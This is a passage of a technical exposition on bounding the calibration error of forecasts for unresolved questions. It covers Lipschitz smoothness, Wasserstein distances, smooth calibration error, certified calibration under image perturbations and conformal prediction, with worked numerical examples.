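Unlike an f-divergence, a smoothness assumption lets us use an answer about next year to bound the answer about the year after, because it limits how much a probability may change between similar cases.

Analysts assume smoothness of two functions. If the calibration curve c(s) is smooth, questions with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71 resolve yes about equally often. If the outcome probability η(x) is smooth, two similar questions are about equally likely to resolve yes. Only smoothness of η(x) lets analysts infer anything about target questions that no resolved question matches. But without smoothness of c(s), they often can't measure calibration error even on resolved questions.

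### Smoothness over forecasts

The forecaster in the running example states only five probabilities, so the analyst has many answers for each. A neural network may output any number between 0 and 1 and never give the same one twice. The analyst then has only one answer per forecast, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

Suppose such a network spreads its forecasts evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and we divide this range into a billion equal intervals. In half of them, picked at random, the true frequency of yes is 0.1 above the forecast, and in the rest it is 0.1 below, so the ECE is 0.1. With 10,000 answers, the chance that any two fall in the same interval is only about 5%. If none do, the record looks exactly like that of a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

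Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, prove that no test escapes this problem. They consider tests that wrongly reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time. If the analyst assumes only that the gap between forecast and frequency varies continuously, every such test has a worst-case chance of at least 95% of missing a calibration error of 0.1, however large the sample. Rejecting 5% of forecasters at random would do as well. Detection becomes possible if the analyst also assumes a limit on how steep the curve can be. For yes-or-no questions, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect then shrinks as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of answers, so halving it takes almost six times as many answers.

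Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, give two ways to bound the ECE from a finite number of answers. The first assumes that the curve's total up-and-down movement stays below a known amount. Finite data can't verify this, but the movement is at most 1 if the curve never falls, which is plausible when more likely events get higher forecasts. The second adds a little random noise to each forecast before issuing it. A noisy forecast of 0.70 may have started as 0.69 or 0.71, so the new curve averages the old one over nearby forecasts, and its slope can't exceed 1/(2h), where h is the size of the noise. This removes the need to assume smoothness, but the bound applies to the noisy forecasts and not to the original ones.

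Adding noise with h = 1/64, which limits the slope to 32, hardly affected how well classifiers ranked film reviews, spam and images. Ciosek and colleagues report that the method still needs about ten million answers to bound the ECE to within 0.01 or 0.02.

None of this helps with the target questions. Adding noise would smooth their calibration curve too, but without data points, a smooth curve could have almost any shape. In the running example, suppose the analyst assumes that the frequency of yes changes by at most 0.2 between one forecast and the next, a slope of at most 1. The largest possible ECE on the target questions then falls from 0.74 to 0.5. The ECE is 0.5 if every target question resolves yes.

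### The range around a resolved question

To limit η(x) on the target questions, the analyst chooses a distance d between questions and a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the outcome probability may change per unit of distance:

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

If x is a target question and x′ a resolved one, then η(x) lies between η(x′) − L·d(x, x′) and η(x′) + L·d(x, x′). Every resolved question gives such a range, and η(x) has to lie in all of them, so

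max [η(x′) − L·d(x, x′)] ≤ η(x) ≤ min [η(x′) + L·d(x, x′)]

where the maximum and the minimum run over the resolved questions x′. The analyst then cuts the range off at 0 and 1.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive these limits for a problem with the same structure. They estimate how well a new policy, such as a rule for choosing which news article to show, would have performed. Their records come from an old policy that never took some of the actions the new one would take, so the outcomes of those actions are missing. They first write the search for the worst case as an optimisation problem that assigns an outcome probability to every unanswered case to make the average as low as possible. The probabilities of any two cases, answered or not, may differ by at most L times the distance between the cases. With n cases there are about n² such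 constraints, and a general-purpose solver could need on the order of n⁵ steps.

The constraints between pairs of target questions are redundant, so the analyst can skip the optimisation and use the formula above. Suppose a resolved question has an outcome probability of 0.8, and L is 1. Target question a is 0.3 away from it, target question b is 0.5 away, and a and b are 0.4 apart. The resolved question implies that a has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and b at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Going through a, the analyst could conclude only that b has a probability of at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The route through a can never give a tighter limit because, by the triangle inequality, it is at least as long as the direct route from the resolved question to b.

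Writing intermediate questions therefore doesn't tighten the bound until some of them resolve. For example, an analyst whose resolved questions extend only a year ahead gets no better bound for questions a century ahead by writing new ones about each decade in between.

The formula gives the sharp range for the frequency of yes at one forecast, but the ECE combines several forecasts, so constraints between target questions can matter. Suppose the forecaster gives half the target questions 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and every question in one half has a near-duplicate in the other. If no resolved question lies nearby, treating the two forecasts separately gives a largest possible ECE of 0.7. Reaching it would require nearly all the questions at 0.3 to resolve yes and nearly all those at 0.7 to resolve no, which smoothness rules out for near-duplicates. The two groups must have about the same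 frequency, so the ECE lies between about 0.2 and 0.5. The lower end is above zero even with no answers, because a single frequency can't match both forecasts.

For the range to be valid, the smoothness limit L has to hold only between each unsupported case and the supported case that anchors it, and within the region where the data already fix the outcome. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) makes this point about the same kind of bound for medical and social treatments. It also gives a reason not to extrapolate with a parametric model. Such a model constrains the outcome inside the observed region too, so a wrong form would make the answer wrong even where the data had settled it.

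### Tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested their intervals on a standard yeast classification data set with 1,299 cases, eight features scaled from 0 to 1, and four classes. A policy scored 1 if it picked a case's true class and 0 if not. The new policy picked each class with the probability that a fitted model gave it. The old policy did the same but never picked a class whose probability was below 5%, so its records had no outcomes for those picks. Because the true classes are known, they could check how often the interval contained the new policy's true score, allowing an error of 0.01 at either end. They drew 10,000 samples of each size.

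| L | Coverage, 1,000 cases | Coverage, 5,000 cases | Coverage, 10,000 cases | Samples of 10,000 cases that L can fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% | 11% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The last row uses Manski's bounds, which hold here by construction, so its coverage falls short at 1,000 cases only because of sampling error. With L = 1 or 2, coverage collapses as the sample grows because the fitted outcome probabilities change faster than L allows between some pairs of observed cases. The constraints then cannot all be met, and no interval exists. We can therefore use the data to rule out an L that is too small.

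Khan and colleagues take the high coverage at L = 4 and 5 as a sign that smoothness at that level is plausible. This is fairly weak evidence, because L = 5 assumes so little that two cases differing by 0.2 in a single feature place no limit on each other.

Khan and colleagues also used records from May 2009, when Yahoo's front page showed visitors featured articles picked at random. They took 16,628 visits and kept only those consistent with a more selective policy, under which visitors with a value of at most 0.5 on one feature saw only articles from a preferred half of the articles. They then asked what the click rate would be if the cutoff were lower. Visitors between the new cutoff and 0.5 would sometimes see an article from the other half, and the visits they kept include no such cases.

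| New cutoff | Visits without overlap | Reduction in width compared with Manski's bounds, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

These reductions are large for an assumption as weak as L = 1, under which the click rates of two visitors at opposite ends of one feature place no limit on each other. This is probably because the distances are short. With a cutoff of 0.40, the visitors without overlap are within 0.1 of the supported region on the feature that matters, so L·d is about 0.1 or less. The gain shrinks as the cutoff moves away from 0.5. A model's predictions, used without bounds, overestimated the click rate, and the error also grew as the cutoff moved away from 0.5.

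The bounds also need good estimates of η(x) on the resolved questions, which are hard to get when the questions have many features. Khan and colleagues prove that the typical error in the estimated bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of cases and k the number of features, and that their own method reaches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error thus takes about 2^(k+2) times as much data, which is 8 times as much with one feature, 1,024 times with eight, and about 4 million times with twenty. The error shrinks this slowly because the limit for a target question depends on η at a single resolved point, and with many features, few other answers lie near any given point. Manski's bounds don't use η(x) at individual points, so four times the data halves their error.

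Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, criticise the method of Khan and colleagues for relying on the fitted model, since its guarantees weaken when the fit is imperfect. Their own intervals account for noise in the answers. They use ordinary confidence intervals where overlap is good, and elsewhere they allow for the worst function that satisfies the limit L. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey that covers the work of Khan and colleagues, argues that a range is the correct form of answer when support is missing and should not count as a failure of the method.

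### The running example

Suppose every target question is at distance d from resolved questions that have the same forecast and resolve yes at the frequency observed for that forecast. At each forecast, the frequency for target questions is then within L·d of the observed one, so L·d works like the earlier cap on the difference between resolved and unresolved questions. With L·d = 0.1, the ECE again lies between 0 and 0.124. With L·d = 0.02, it lies between 0.008 and 0.044.

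Smoothness gives a reason for the size of the cap, which now grows with the distance d. If the target questions at a given forecast are at different distances, their average distance replaces d.

World B, where no institution survives the century, requires L·d to be at least 0.87, because the frequency at forecast 0.9 falls from 0.87 to 0. World A, where the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, requires L·d to be at least 0.04, because the frequency at forecast 0.7 has to rise from 0.66 to 0.70. The assumption L·d = 0.02 excludes both worlds, so it is strong enough to imply that the forecaster is miscalibrated on questions nobody has answered.

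The result also depends on which resolved questions are nearest to the target questions. In the earlier example, the frequency of 0.66 at forecast 0.7 was an average over month-ahead questions, which resolved yes 70% of the time, and year-ahead questions, which did so 50% of the time. If the nearest neighbours are all year-ahead questions, then L·d = 0.1 puts the frequency at forecast 0.7 between 0.4 and 0.6. The ECE then lies between 0.02 and 0.156 instead of between 0 and 0.124.

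### Learning L from the data

The analyst still needs a value for L. Individual resolutions don't provide one, because two nearly identical questions can resolve differently by chance, which makes the slope between them enormous. So the analyst has to fit a model of η(x) first and measure its slopes. Khan and colleagues take the steepest of these slopes between any two resolved cases as a lower limit on L. They advise fitting a smooth model, because one that jumps between values, as a decision tree does, produces a very large L.

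Data from a sample of inputs can give only a lower limit on a function's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere in the space. Estimating an upper limit would require sampling every input. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes this point about computer simulations that are too slow to run at every input. Keslin constructs a lower confidence limit, the smallest L for which some function with that constant fits the observed averages acceptably well. As the number of sampled inputs grows, the test behind this limit eventually rejects any value below the true constant. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves a similar result for the smallest L consistent with the data, which converges to the sampled function's true constant.

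Neither result helps outside the support, because the data contain no information about slopes in regions with no sampled inputs. For example, if questions forecast at 0.7 resolve yes 70% of the time at every horizon up to a year, the smallest L that fits is zero for changes in horizon. An analyst who adopted that L would conclude that questions forecast at 0.7 a century ahead also resolve yes exactly 70% of the time.

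Khan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both recommend varying L instead of committing to one value. The analyst finds the breakdown value of L for a conclusion and judges whether slopes that steep are plausible. In the Yahoo data, for example, a policy with a cutoff of 0.3 is certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% if L is at most 0.5. Ma and colleagues also use the slopes in the region where overlap is good as a benchmark for the breakdown value.

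The running example fails this comparison. An ECE of at most 0.1 requires L·d to be at most 0.076. If we measure the distance between horizons in tenfold steps, a year and a decade are one step apart, and a year and a century are two. If the longest resolved horizon is a year, century-ahead questions have d = 2, so L can be at most 0.038 per step. But between a month and a year, which are 1.08 steps apart, the frequency at forecast 0.7 fell from 0.70 to 0.50, a slope of 0.185 per step. If the slope were the same at all five forecasts, the resolved questions would support an ECE of at most 0.1 only for horizons up to about 2.6 years.

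### Slopes no steeper than those observed

An analyst can get a finite range without choosing L by assuming that the steepest slopes are already in the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that, in each direction, the function's slope outside the observed region stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. To bound the function at a new point, they start from an observed point and follow the largest slope for the upper limit and the smallest for the lower one. They repeat this from every observed point and keep the tightest limits.

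Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this assumption uses the sign of the slope. Suppose that at forecast 0.7, the frequency of yes is 0.50 at a horizon of one year, and that everywhere between a month and a year it falls by 0.10 to 0.25 per tenfold increase in horizon. Under the assumption, the two tenfold steps from a year to a century lower it by 0.20 to 0.50, so it ends between 0 and 0.30, at least 0.40 below the forecast. The Lipschitz assumption with L = 0.25 allows any frequency from 0 to 1, because the decline might reverse.

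The assumption also has a version for curvature, which extends the observed function from the starting point with the slope it has there and lets the curvature vary within its observed range.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested the approach on two real data sets. In one, they predicted the mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and in the other, the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from measurements such as shell length. They sorted the cases by crown area or length, cut them into eight groups, and predicted each group from the other seven, using ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Four standard methods fell short of 80% on some groups. After Pfister and Bühlmann widened the ranges according to their assumption, coverage no longer fell short, but the ranges were somewhat wider than necessary.

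These are favourable cases. Six of the eight groups have observed cases on both sides, and the two at the ends are next to observed cases. Leaf mass also probably grows with crown area in much the same way for trees of all sizes. Century-ahead questions are a hundred times further off than the longest resolved horizon in the example, with resolved questions on only one side. Pfister and Bühlmann's simulations don't show whether the bounds would hold that far out, because every simulated function satisfies the assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann call the assumption "uncheckable", and they show a function that steepens beyond the observed region and goes outside the bounds.

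If the observed slopes all have the same sign, the assumption must eventually fail for probabilities. A frequency that starts at 0.50 at one year and falls by at least 0.10 with each tenfold increase in time reaches zero by 100,000 years, and any further decline would make it negative. Applying the assumption to the log-odds avoids this contradiction, but it also changes the bounds at a century.

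The method also can't extrapolate to a new category. Pfister and Bühlmann apply it separately within each category of case, so if no resolved question is about the same kind of technology as the target question, there is no observed slope to start from.

### The choice of distance

The meaning of a value of L depends on how distance is measured. The month-ahead and year-ahead frequencies at forecast 0.7 show how much the choice of measure matters. For each of three ways of measuring the distance between horizons, the table uses the smallest L that fits both frequencies, with the horizon h in years.

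| Distance between two horizons | Smallest L | L·d from a year to a century | Possible frequency a century ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1/h | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Tenfold steps | 0.185 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Difference in years | 0.218 | 21.6 | 0 to 1 |

All three rows use the same data and the same rule for choosing L. Measuring distance by 1/h gives a very narrow range, but only because it treats the step from a year to a century as eleven times smaller than the step from a month to a year. Also assuming that the frequency never rises with the horizon would lower the upper end to 0.50 in every row.

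A question's subject and wording, unlike its horizon, are not numbers, so an analyst might represent them with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Embeddings reflect the topic of a text better than what it asserts. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, the sentence's similarity to its negation was 0.93 to 0.97, which was higher than its similarity to the paraphrase in eight models and equal in the ninth. In a larger collection of sentence pairs that people had rated as roughly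 equivalent, a sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner about half the time. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with a different model, where negating one of two nearly identical sentences about research grants raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

Suppose a question has an outcome probability of 0.9, so its negation has a probability of 0.1. If their similarity is 0.95 and distance is 1 minus similarity, they are 0.05 apart, and L must be at least 0.8/0.05 = 16. With L = 16, a resolved question places no limit on the outcome probability of any question more than 1/16, or 0.0625, away. In at least seven of Cao's nine models, the paraphrase of the polar bear sentence is further than that from the original, so even the answer to a reworded version of the same question would give no bound.

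Distance measured as 1 minus cosine similarity also violates the triangle inequality. Two lists at right angles are 1 apart, but a list halfway between them is only 0.29 from each, so the path through it totals 0.59. Unanswered questions can therefore tighten the bounds, and the formula of Khan and colleagues is no longer sharp. With 90 equal steps the total falls to 0.014. If the limit L applied to every possible point along the way, the steps could be arbitrarily small, and η(x) would have to be the same for all questions. The straight-line distance between the lists, scaled to equal length, obeys the triangle inequality. But the negation then requires an L of at least 2.5, and a resolved question places no limit on questions whose similarity to it is below about 0.92, so the bounds are hardly more useful.

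An analyst can remove the negations by rewording those questions positively and swapping their answers. Other small changes in wording are harder to handle. "Will this institution exist in 2030?" and "Will this institution exist in 2130?" differ by one digit, and an embedding may well place them close together. Describing questions by many separate features can instead place them too far apart, since Khan and colleagues warn that most points in a space with very many dimensions are far from each other, which makes the bounds loose. They also warn that for categorical features, such as a question's subject, the probability may be smooth only with a large L.

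The analyst can also adapt the distance measure to the task. Cao gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that separate negations from paraphrases, which makes the models considerably better at telling the two apart. Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds adapt in a similar way automatically, widening only in directions where the observed slopes vary. In their simulations, ranking points by the width of the bounds identified about three quarters of them as safe to predict, compared with about half when ranking by distance to the nearest observed case.

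Both adjustments are learned from examples. Cao's weights come from sentences paired with known paraphrases and negations, and Pfister and Bühlmann's widths come from cases with known outcomes. An analyst likewise needs questions whose dates have passed to learn how much weight to give a question's date.

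## Worst cases over Wasserstein ambiguity sets

Smoothness limits what can happen at one target question, given its distance from the resolved ones. Calibration is a property of a whole set of questions, so bounding it also requires a measure of how far apart two sets are. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, adds up the distances between individual questions, which f-divergences ignore.

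### The cost of moving questions

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of questions is the least average distance that the questions in one set must move to match the distribution of the other. In the earlier example at forecast 0.7, 80% of the resolved questions looked a month ahead and 20% a year, while 20% of the target questions looked a month ahead, 50% a year and 30% a century. Measured in tenfold steps of horizon, a month is 1.08 steps from a year and 3.08 steps from a century. Out of every 100 resolved questions, 60 month-ahead ones have to move, 30 to a year and 30 to a century. The distance is therefore 0.3 × 1.08 + 0.3 × 3.08 ≈ 1.25.

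The next table changes only the horizon of the last 30% of the target questions.

| Horizon of the last 30% | Wasserstein distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 10 years | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 100 years | 1.25 | 0.60 |

Because no resolved question has any of these horizons, total variation is the same in all three rows and KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance still reflects how far apart the horizons are, even when the resolved and target questions have none in common. If every resolved question looks exactly a year ahead, the distance is 2 when every target question looks a century ahead and about 0.001 when every target question looks a year and a day ahead.

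Formally, a transport plan π pairs draws z from P with draws z′ from Q, and the distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E[d(z, z′)]

For a single numerical feature, the 1-Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses this form because computing it only requires sorting the samples.

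The Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality makes the Wasserstein distance useful for worst cases. If a function g changes by at most M per unit of distance, its averages under P and Q differ by at most M · W(P, Q). Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) give a short proof in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Under any plan for moving P onto Q, the difference between the two averages is the average of g(z) − g(z′), which is at most M times the average distance moved. The smallest average distance over all plans is W(P, Q), which gives the bound.

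A Wasserstein ball can give positive probability to events that have never happened, whereas a KL ball keeps them at zero. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, ask how badly the results of an old clinical trial could mislead the analysts of a new one. They define the distance between two patients as the difference in their recorded traits plus the difference in their outcomes, so changing an outcome from no to yes adds 1 to the distance. If the outcome has frequency μ, its highest frequency in a ball of radius ρ is μ + ρ, capped at 1, and this worst case changes only the patients' outcomes, not their traits. With a radius of 0.1, an event's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.11, or from 0 to 0.1 if the event has never occurred.

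The same formula shows why a ball around question-answer pairs gives loose bounds. If the target questions lie 2 units from the resolved ones, the ball needs a radius of at least 2 to include them. But a ball that large also includes distributions in which the answers are flipped, so the frequency of yes can be anything from 0 to 1. It is better to treat shifts in the questions and shifts in the answers separately.

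### The expected calibration error jumps

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality applies to functions that change gradually, but the ECE can jump when forecasts barely change. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of 0 if exactly half the questions resolve yes. If each forecast then moves by a tiny amount ε, up on the questions that resolve yes and down on those that resolve no, the outcomes stay the same. But every question at 0.5 + ε now resolves yes and every question at 0.5 − ε resolves no, so the ECE is 0.5 − ε, or 0.499 when ε = 0.001.

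Every Wasserstein ball around the original forecast-answer pairs, however small, therefore contains a case with an ECE of almost 0.5. The same change to the running example raises its ECE from 0.024 to almost 0.354, the average distance between its forecasts and the answers. So even over an arbitrarily small ball, the worst case reaches nearly half of the no-assumption limit of 0.74.

Binning the forecasts doesn't fix this. If 0.5 is a bin boundary, forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 fall into different bins, and the binned ECE is also 0.499.

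Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, doubt that such cases matter much in practice. They describe exactly where the ECE is discontinuous and construct a continuous alternative by smoothing the raw scores behind a classifier's probabilities. On pre-trained image classifiers, the binned ECE closely tracked the continuous version. This is some reassurance about ECE figures for ordinary classifiers on resolved data, but it doesn't help the worst-case bound, which has to cover every distribution in the ball, including ones that no ordinary classifier would produce.

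The problem is less severe in the running example, because the analyst can see the target forecasts and they take only five values, which rules out forecasts such as 0.501. Exchanging answers between neighbouring forecasts then raises the ECE most for a given distance, for instance by moving some yes answers from 0.7 to 0.5 and as many no answers from 0.5 to 0.7. Each answer moves only 0.2, whereas flipping it would count as a distance of 1. With the mix of forecasts fixed, the ECE can rise by up to five times the Wasserstein distance between the sets of pairs, so a radius of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.274. The factor is one divided by the spacing of the forecasts, and it would be 100 for a forecaster that rounds to whole percentages.

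### Smooth calibration error

The jump comes from the weights in the formula for the ECE. As the section on f-divergences showed, the ECE is the largest value of E[v(s)(Y − s)] over all weights v(s) between −1 and 1. The weights can be −1 at 0.499 and +1 at 0.501, so they can exploit any tiny difference between forecasts. Kakade and Foster proposed in 2008 to forbid this. Their smooth calibration error is

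smCE = max over v of E[v(s)(Y − s)], with v(s) between −1 and 1 and |v(s) − v(s′)| ≤ |s − s′|

The second condition makes v 1-Lipschitz. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that without this condition, the definition gives the ECE. The smooth calibration error is therefore never larger than the ECE.

For the forecaster that moved from 0.5 to 0.5 ± ε, the weights at the two forecasts can differ by at most 2ε, so the smooth calibration error is ε(0.5 − ε). With ε = 0.001, the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005, while the ECE is 0.499.

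Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list four desirable properties of a miscalibration measure. It should keep the practical benefits of calibration, be easy to measure from forecasts and answers, change very little when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, and extend beyond yes-or-no questions. The ECE has only the first property. The smooth calibration error has the first three.

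In the running example, the differences between frequency and forecast on the resolved questions are +0.02, +0.03, 0, −0.04 and −0.03. The ECE counts each of them in full, with weights of +1 at the low forecasts and −1 at the high ones. Smooth weights can't change from +1 to −1 between 0.3 and 0.7. The smooth weights that give the largest error are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −1, for a smooth calibration error of about 0.009. Part of the drop from the ECE of 0.024 reflects a real difference between the two measures, because nearby errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the smooth one.

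Now suppose a forecast-answer pair moves from (s, y) to (s′, y′). The quantity inside the average changes by

v(s)(y − s) − v(s′)(y′ − s′) = [v(s) − v(s′)](y − s) + v(s′)[(y − y′) − (s − s′)]

The first product is at most |s − s′|, because v changes no faster than the forecast and y − s lies between −1 and 1. The second is at most |y − y′| + |s − s′|, because v also lies between −1 and 1. Together they come to at most 2|s − s′| + |y − y′|. This holds for every permitted v, and therefore for the maximum:

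smCE_Q ≤ smCE_P + 2 × (average movement of forecasts) + (average movement of answers)

A small Wasserstein ball around the resolved pairs thus contains only small changes in the smooth calibration error.

Smooth calibration error can also be interpreted in terms of transport. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) consider the Wasserstein distance from a forecaster's forecast-answer pairs to the nearest perfectly calibrated set of pairs. Their characterisation, combined with a theorem from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), implies that this distance is between half and twice the smooth calibration error. If the error is 0.094, for example, some perfectly calibrated set of pairs lies within a distance of 0.188.

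It is also easier to estimate than the ECE. Qiao notes that a linear program can compute it and that estimating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² answers, without the smoothness assumption needed to estimate the ECE of a forecaster with continuous output.

Smooth calibration error gives a weaker guarantee to people who act on the forecasts. A forecaster that gives 0.501 whenever the answer is yes and 0.499 whenever it is no has a smooth calibration error of almost zero, yet someone who noticed the pattern could answer every question correctly. Gopalan and colleagues construct forecasters with an arbitrarily small smooth calibration error whose users suffer an average loss of 1, on a scale from −1 to 1, when relabelling the forecasts would have cut it to 0. One remedy is to add random noise to each forecast before acting on it. With a well-chosen amount of noise, the user's loss exceeds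 that of the nearest calibrated forecaster by at most a constant multiple of the square root of the smooth calibration error, so halving this bound takes a fourfold reduction in the error.

### From the distance between questions to a bound

The bound on smCE_Q needs the movement of the answers, which the analyst can't observe on target questions. Smoothness supplies it. Assume that the same outcome probability η(x) applies to both sets and changes by at most L per unit of distance between questions, and that the forecaster's own output changes by at most K per unit. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the resolved and the target questions, measured on their features alone. The derivation has three steps:

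1. Pair resolved and target questions according to the cheapest transport plan, so that the average distance within a pair is W.
2. The two forecasts in a pair differ by at most K times the distance between the questions, so the forecasts move by at most K · W on average.
3. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each pair, and let each question resolve yes if the number is below its outcome probability. Each answer then has the right probability, and the two answers differ only if the number falls between the two probabilities. They differ in at most a share L · W of the pairs.

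Inserting both movements into the earlier inequality gives

smCE_Q ≤ smCE_P + (2K + L) · W

Suppose K = 0.2, L = 0.3 and W = 0.1. The added term is then (0.4 + 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.07. If the analyst knows only that the ECE on the resolved questions is 0.024, the smooth calibration error there is at most 0.024, so the bound for the target questions is 0.094. If the analyst knows that the smooth calibration error is exactly 0.009, the bound is 0.079.

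The analyst doesn't have to assume a value for K, because the forecasts on both sets are known and their average movement can be computed from the transport plan. In the running example, both sets have the same mix of forecasts. If each target question can be paired with a resolved one that has the same forecast, with the average distance still 0.1, the forecasts don't move and the bound is 0.009 + 0.03 = 0.039. The argument in the section on smoothness then also bounds the plain ECE, at 0.024 + 0.03 = 0.054. The Wasserstein version is therefore most useful when the target questions receive forecasts that no resolved question received.

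The analyst can also estimate the distance W without any answers. With one feature, the analyst sorts both samples, and with several, an optimisation program finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Chance differences between samples make the estimate too high on average, which is the safe direction, but with many features it may take a very large sample to make the excess small. The analyst still has to assume L, and the whole bound depends on that assumption.

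The assumption of a common η(x) can also fail. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) treats the two problems separately for a predictor's errors, with one term for the shift in inputs, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, and another for the change in the relation between input and answer. In the bound here, if the outcome probabilities of target questions differ from the common η(x) by 0.05 on average, the bound rises by 0.05. Without answers to those questions, the size of this difference is as much a guess as L.

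For century-ahead questions the bound is finite but weak. Between a month and a year, the frequency at forecast 0.7 had a slope of 0.185 per tenfold increase in horizon. Suppose L equals this slope for all the target questions. If the resolved questions look a year ahead, W is 2, and the bound is 0.009 + 0.37 ≈ 0.38 even with identical forecasts. With no assumption, the smooth calibration error in the running example can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches if every target question resolves the same way.

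An average distance can also hide a few very distant questions. W is 0.1 if every target question is 0.1 away from the resolved ones, but also if 95% of them coincide with resolved questions and 5% are 2 units away. The bound of 0.094 applies to the whole set in both cases. In the second case, applying the same formula to the distant 5% alone adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which makes the bound for those questions useless. An analyst who cares mainly about the distant questions should compute the distance for them separately.

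### Certified calibration under small perturbations

Most published bounds of this kind concern images that have been deliberately altered slightly. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) made imperceptible changes to photographs that altered a classifier's stated confidence but not its chosen label. One such attack raised the ECE of a standard network on the ImageNet photo collection from 0.037 to 0.472. Monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the attack because the labels stayed the same.

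Emde and colleagues consider the worst case over all perturbations up to a given size. They average a classifier's output over many noisy copies of each image, which gives provable limits on how far the confidence can move and a radius within which the label can't change, so only the confidence varies. The worst-case Brier score has a simple formula, in which every correct prediction gets the lowest confidence its limits allow and every incorrect one gets the highest. The worst-case ECE is harder to compute because a tiny change in confidence can push a prediction into another bin, so they also search over the assignment of predictions to bins.

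On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the resulting worst-case ECE for conventionally hardened networks rose quickly with the size of the perturbation:

| Radius of the perturbation | Worst-case ECE |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.109 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 |
| 0.50 | 0.493 |
| 1.00 | 0.564 |

Training the networks against attacks on calibration lowered the last figure to 0.471. Even the largest radius is a small change. If spread evenly, it changes each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 2% of its range. The figures are also only approximate certificates, because the search may miss a higher maximum.

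Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, offer a cheaper method that works on any trained network and needs no noisy copies. Within each bin of similar confidences, their limit on the calibration error is the sum of three terms:

- the error measured on unaltered images;
- a margin for the limited number of images;
- a Lipschitz constant for the confidence, multiplied by the radius of the perturbation.

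This bound is similar in form to the one in the previous subsection, but its Lipschitz constant is a property of the network, which anyone can examine, rather than of the world.

They tested it on 11 medical image tasks with four networks and five kinds of perturbation, 220 settings in all, at a radius of 0.1. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled those used to compute the limits, the limits held in 90% to 99% of the bins. Limits from two simpler methods, which measure the error on perturbed images, held in fewer than half of the bins.

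Much of this success comes from loose limits. On those eight tasks, the average gap between the limit and the measured error was between 0.44 and 0.59 for one of the networks, and between 0.32 and 0.50 for two others. A well-calibrated bin could thus receive a limit of about 0.5. The guarantee is also not strict. Fillioux and colleagues approximate the Lipschitz constant by the slope at the original image, which may be smaller than the slope elsewhere within the radius. Their margin for sampling error also doesn't cover predictions that the perturbation makes wrong, so they bound the movement of the forecasts but not that of the answers.

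The other three tasks use organ images whose training and test sets differ in some ways, so the method was tested on new images as well as perturbed ones. For one network, the limits held in only 23% to 57% of the bins, depending on the perturbation. This failure is expected, because none of the three terms accounts for a difference between the training and test sets.

### Prediction sets under Wasserstein shift

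Conformal prediction has produced a second group of Wasserstein bounds. For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels. It scores each possible label, for example as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to it, and includes every label whose score is below a threshold set on past cases. The set contains the true label at least as often as promised if scores on new cases have the same distribution as scores on past ones.

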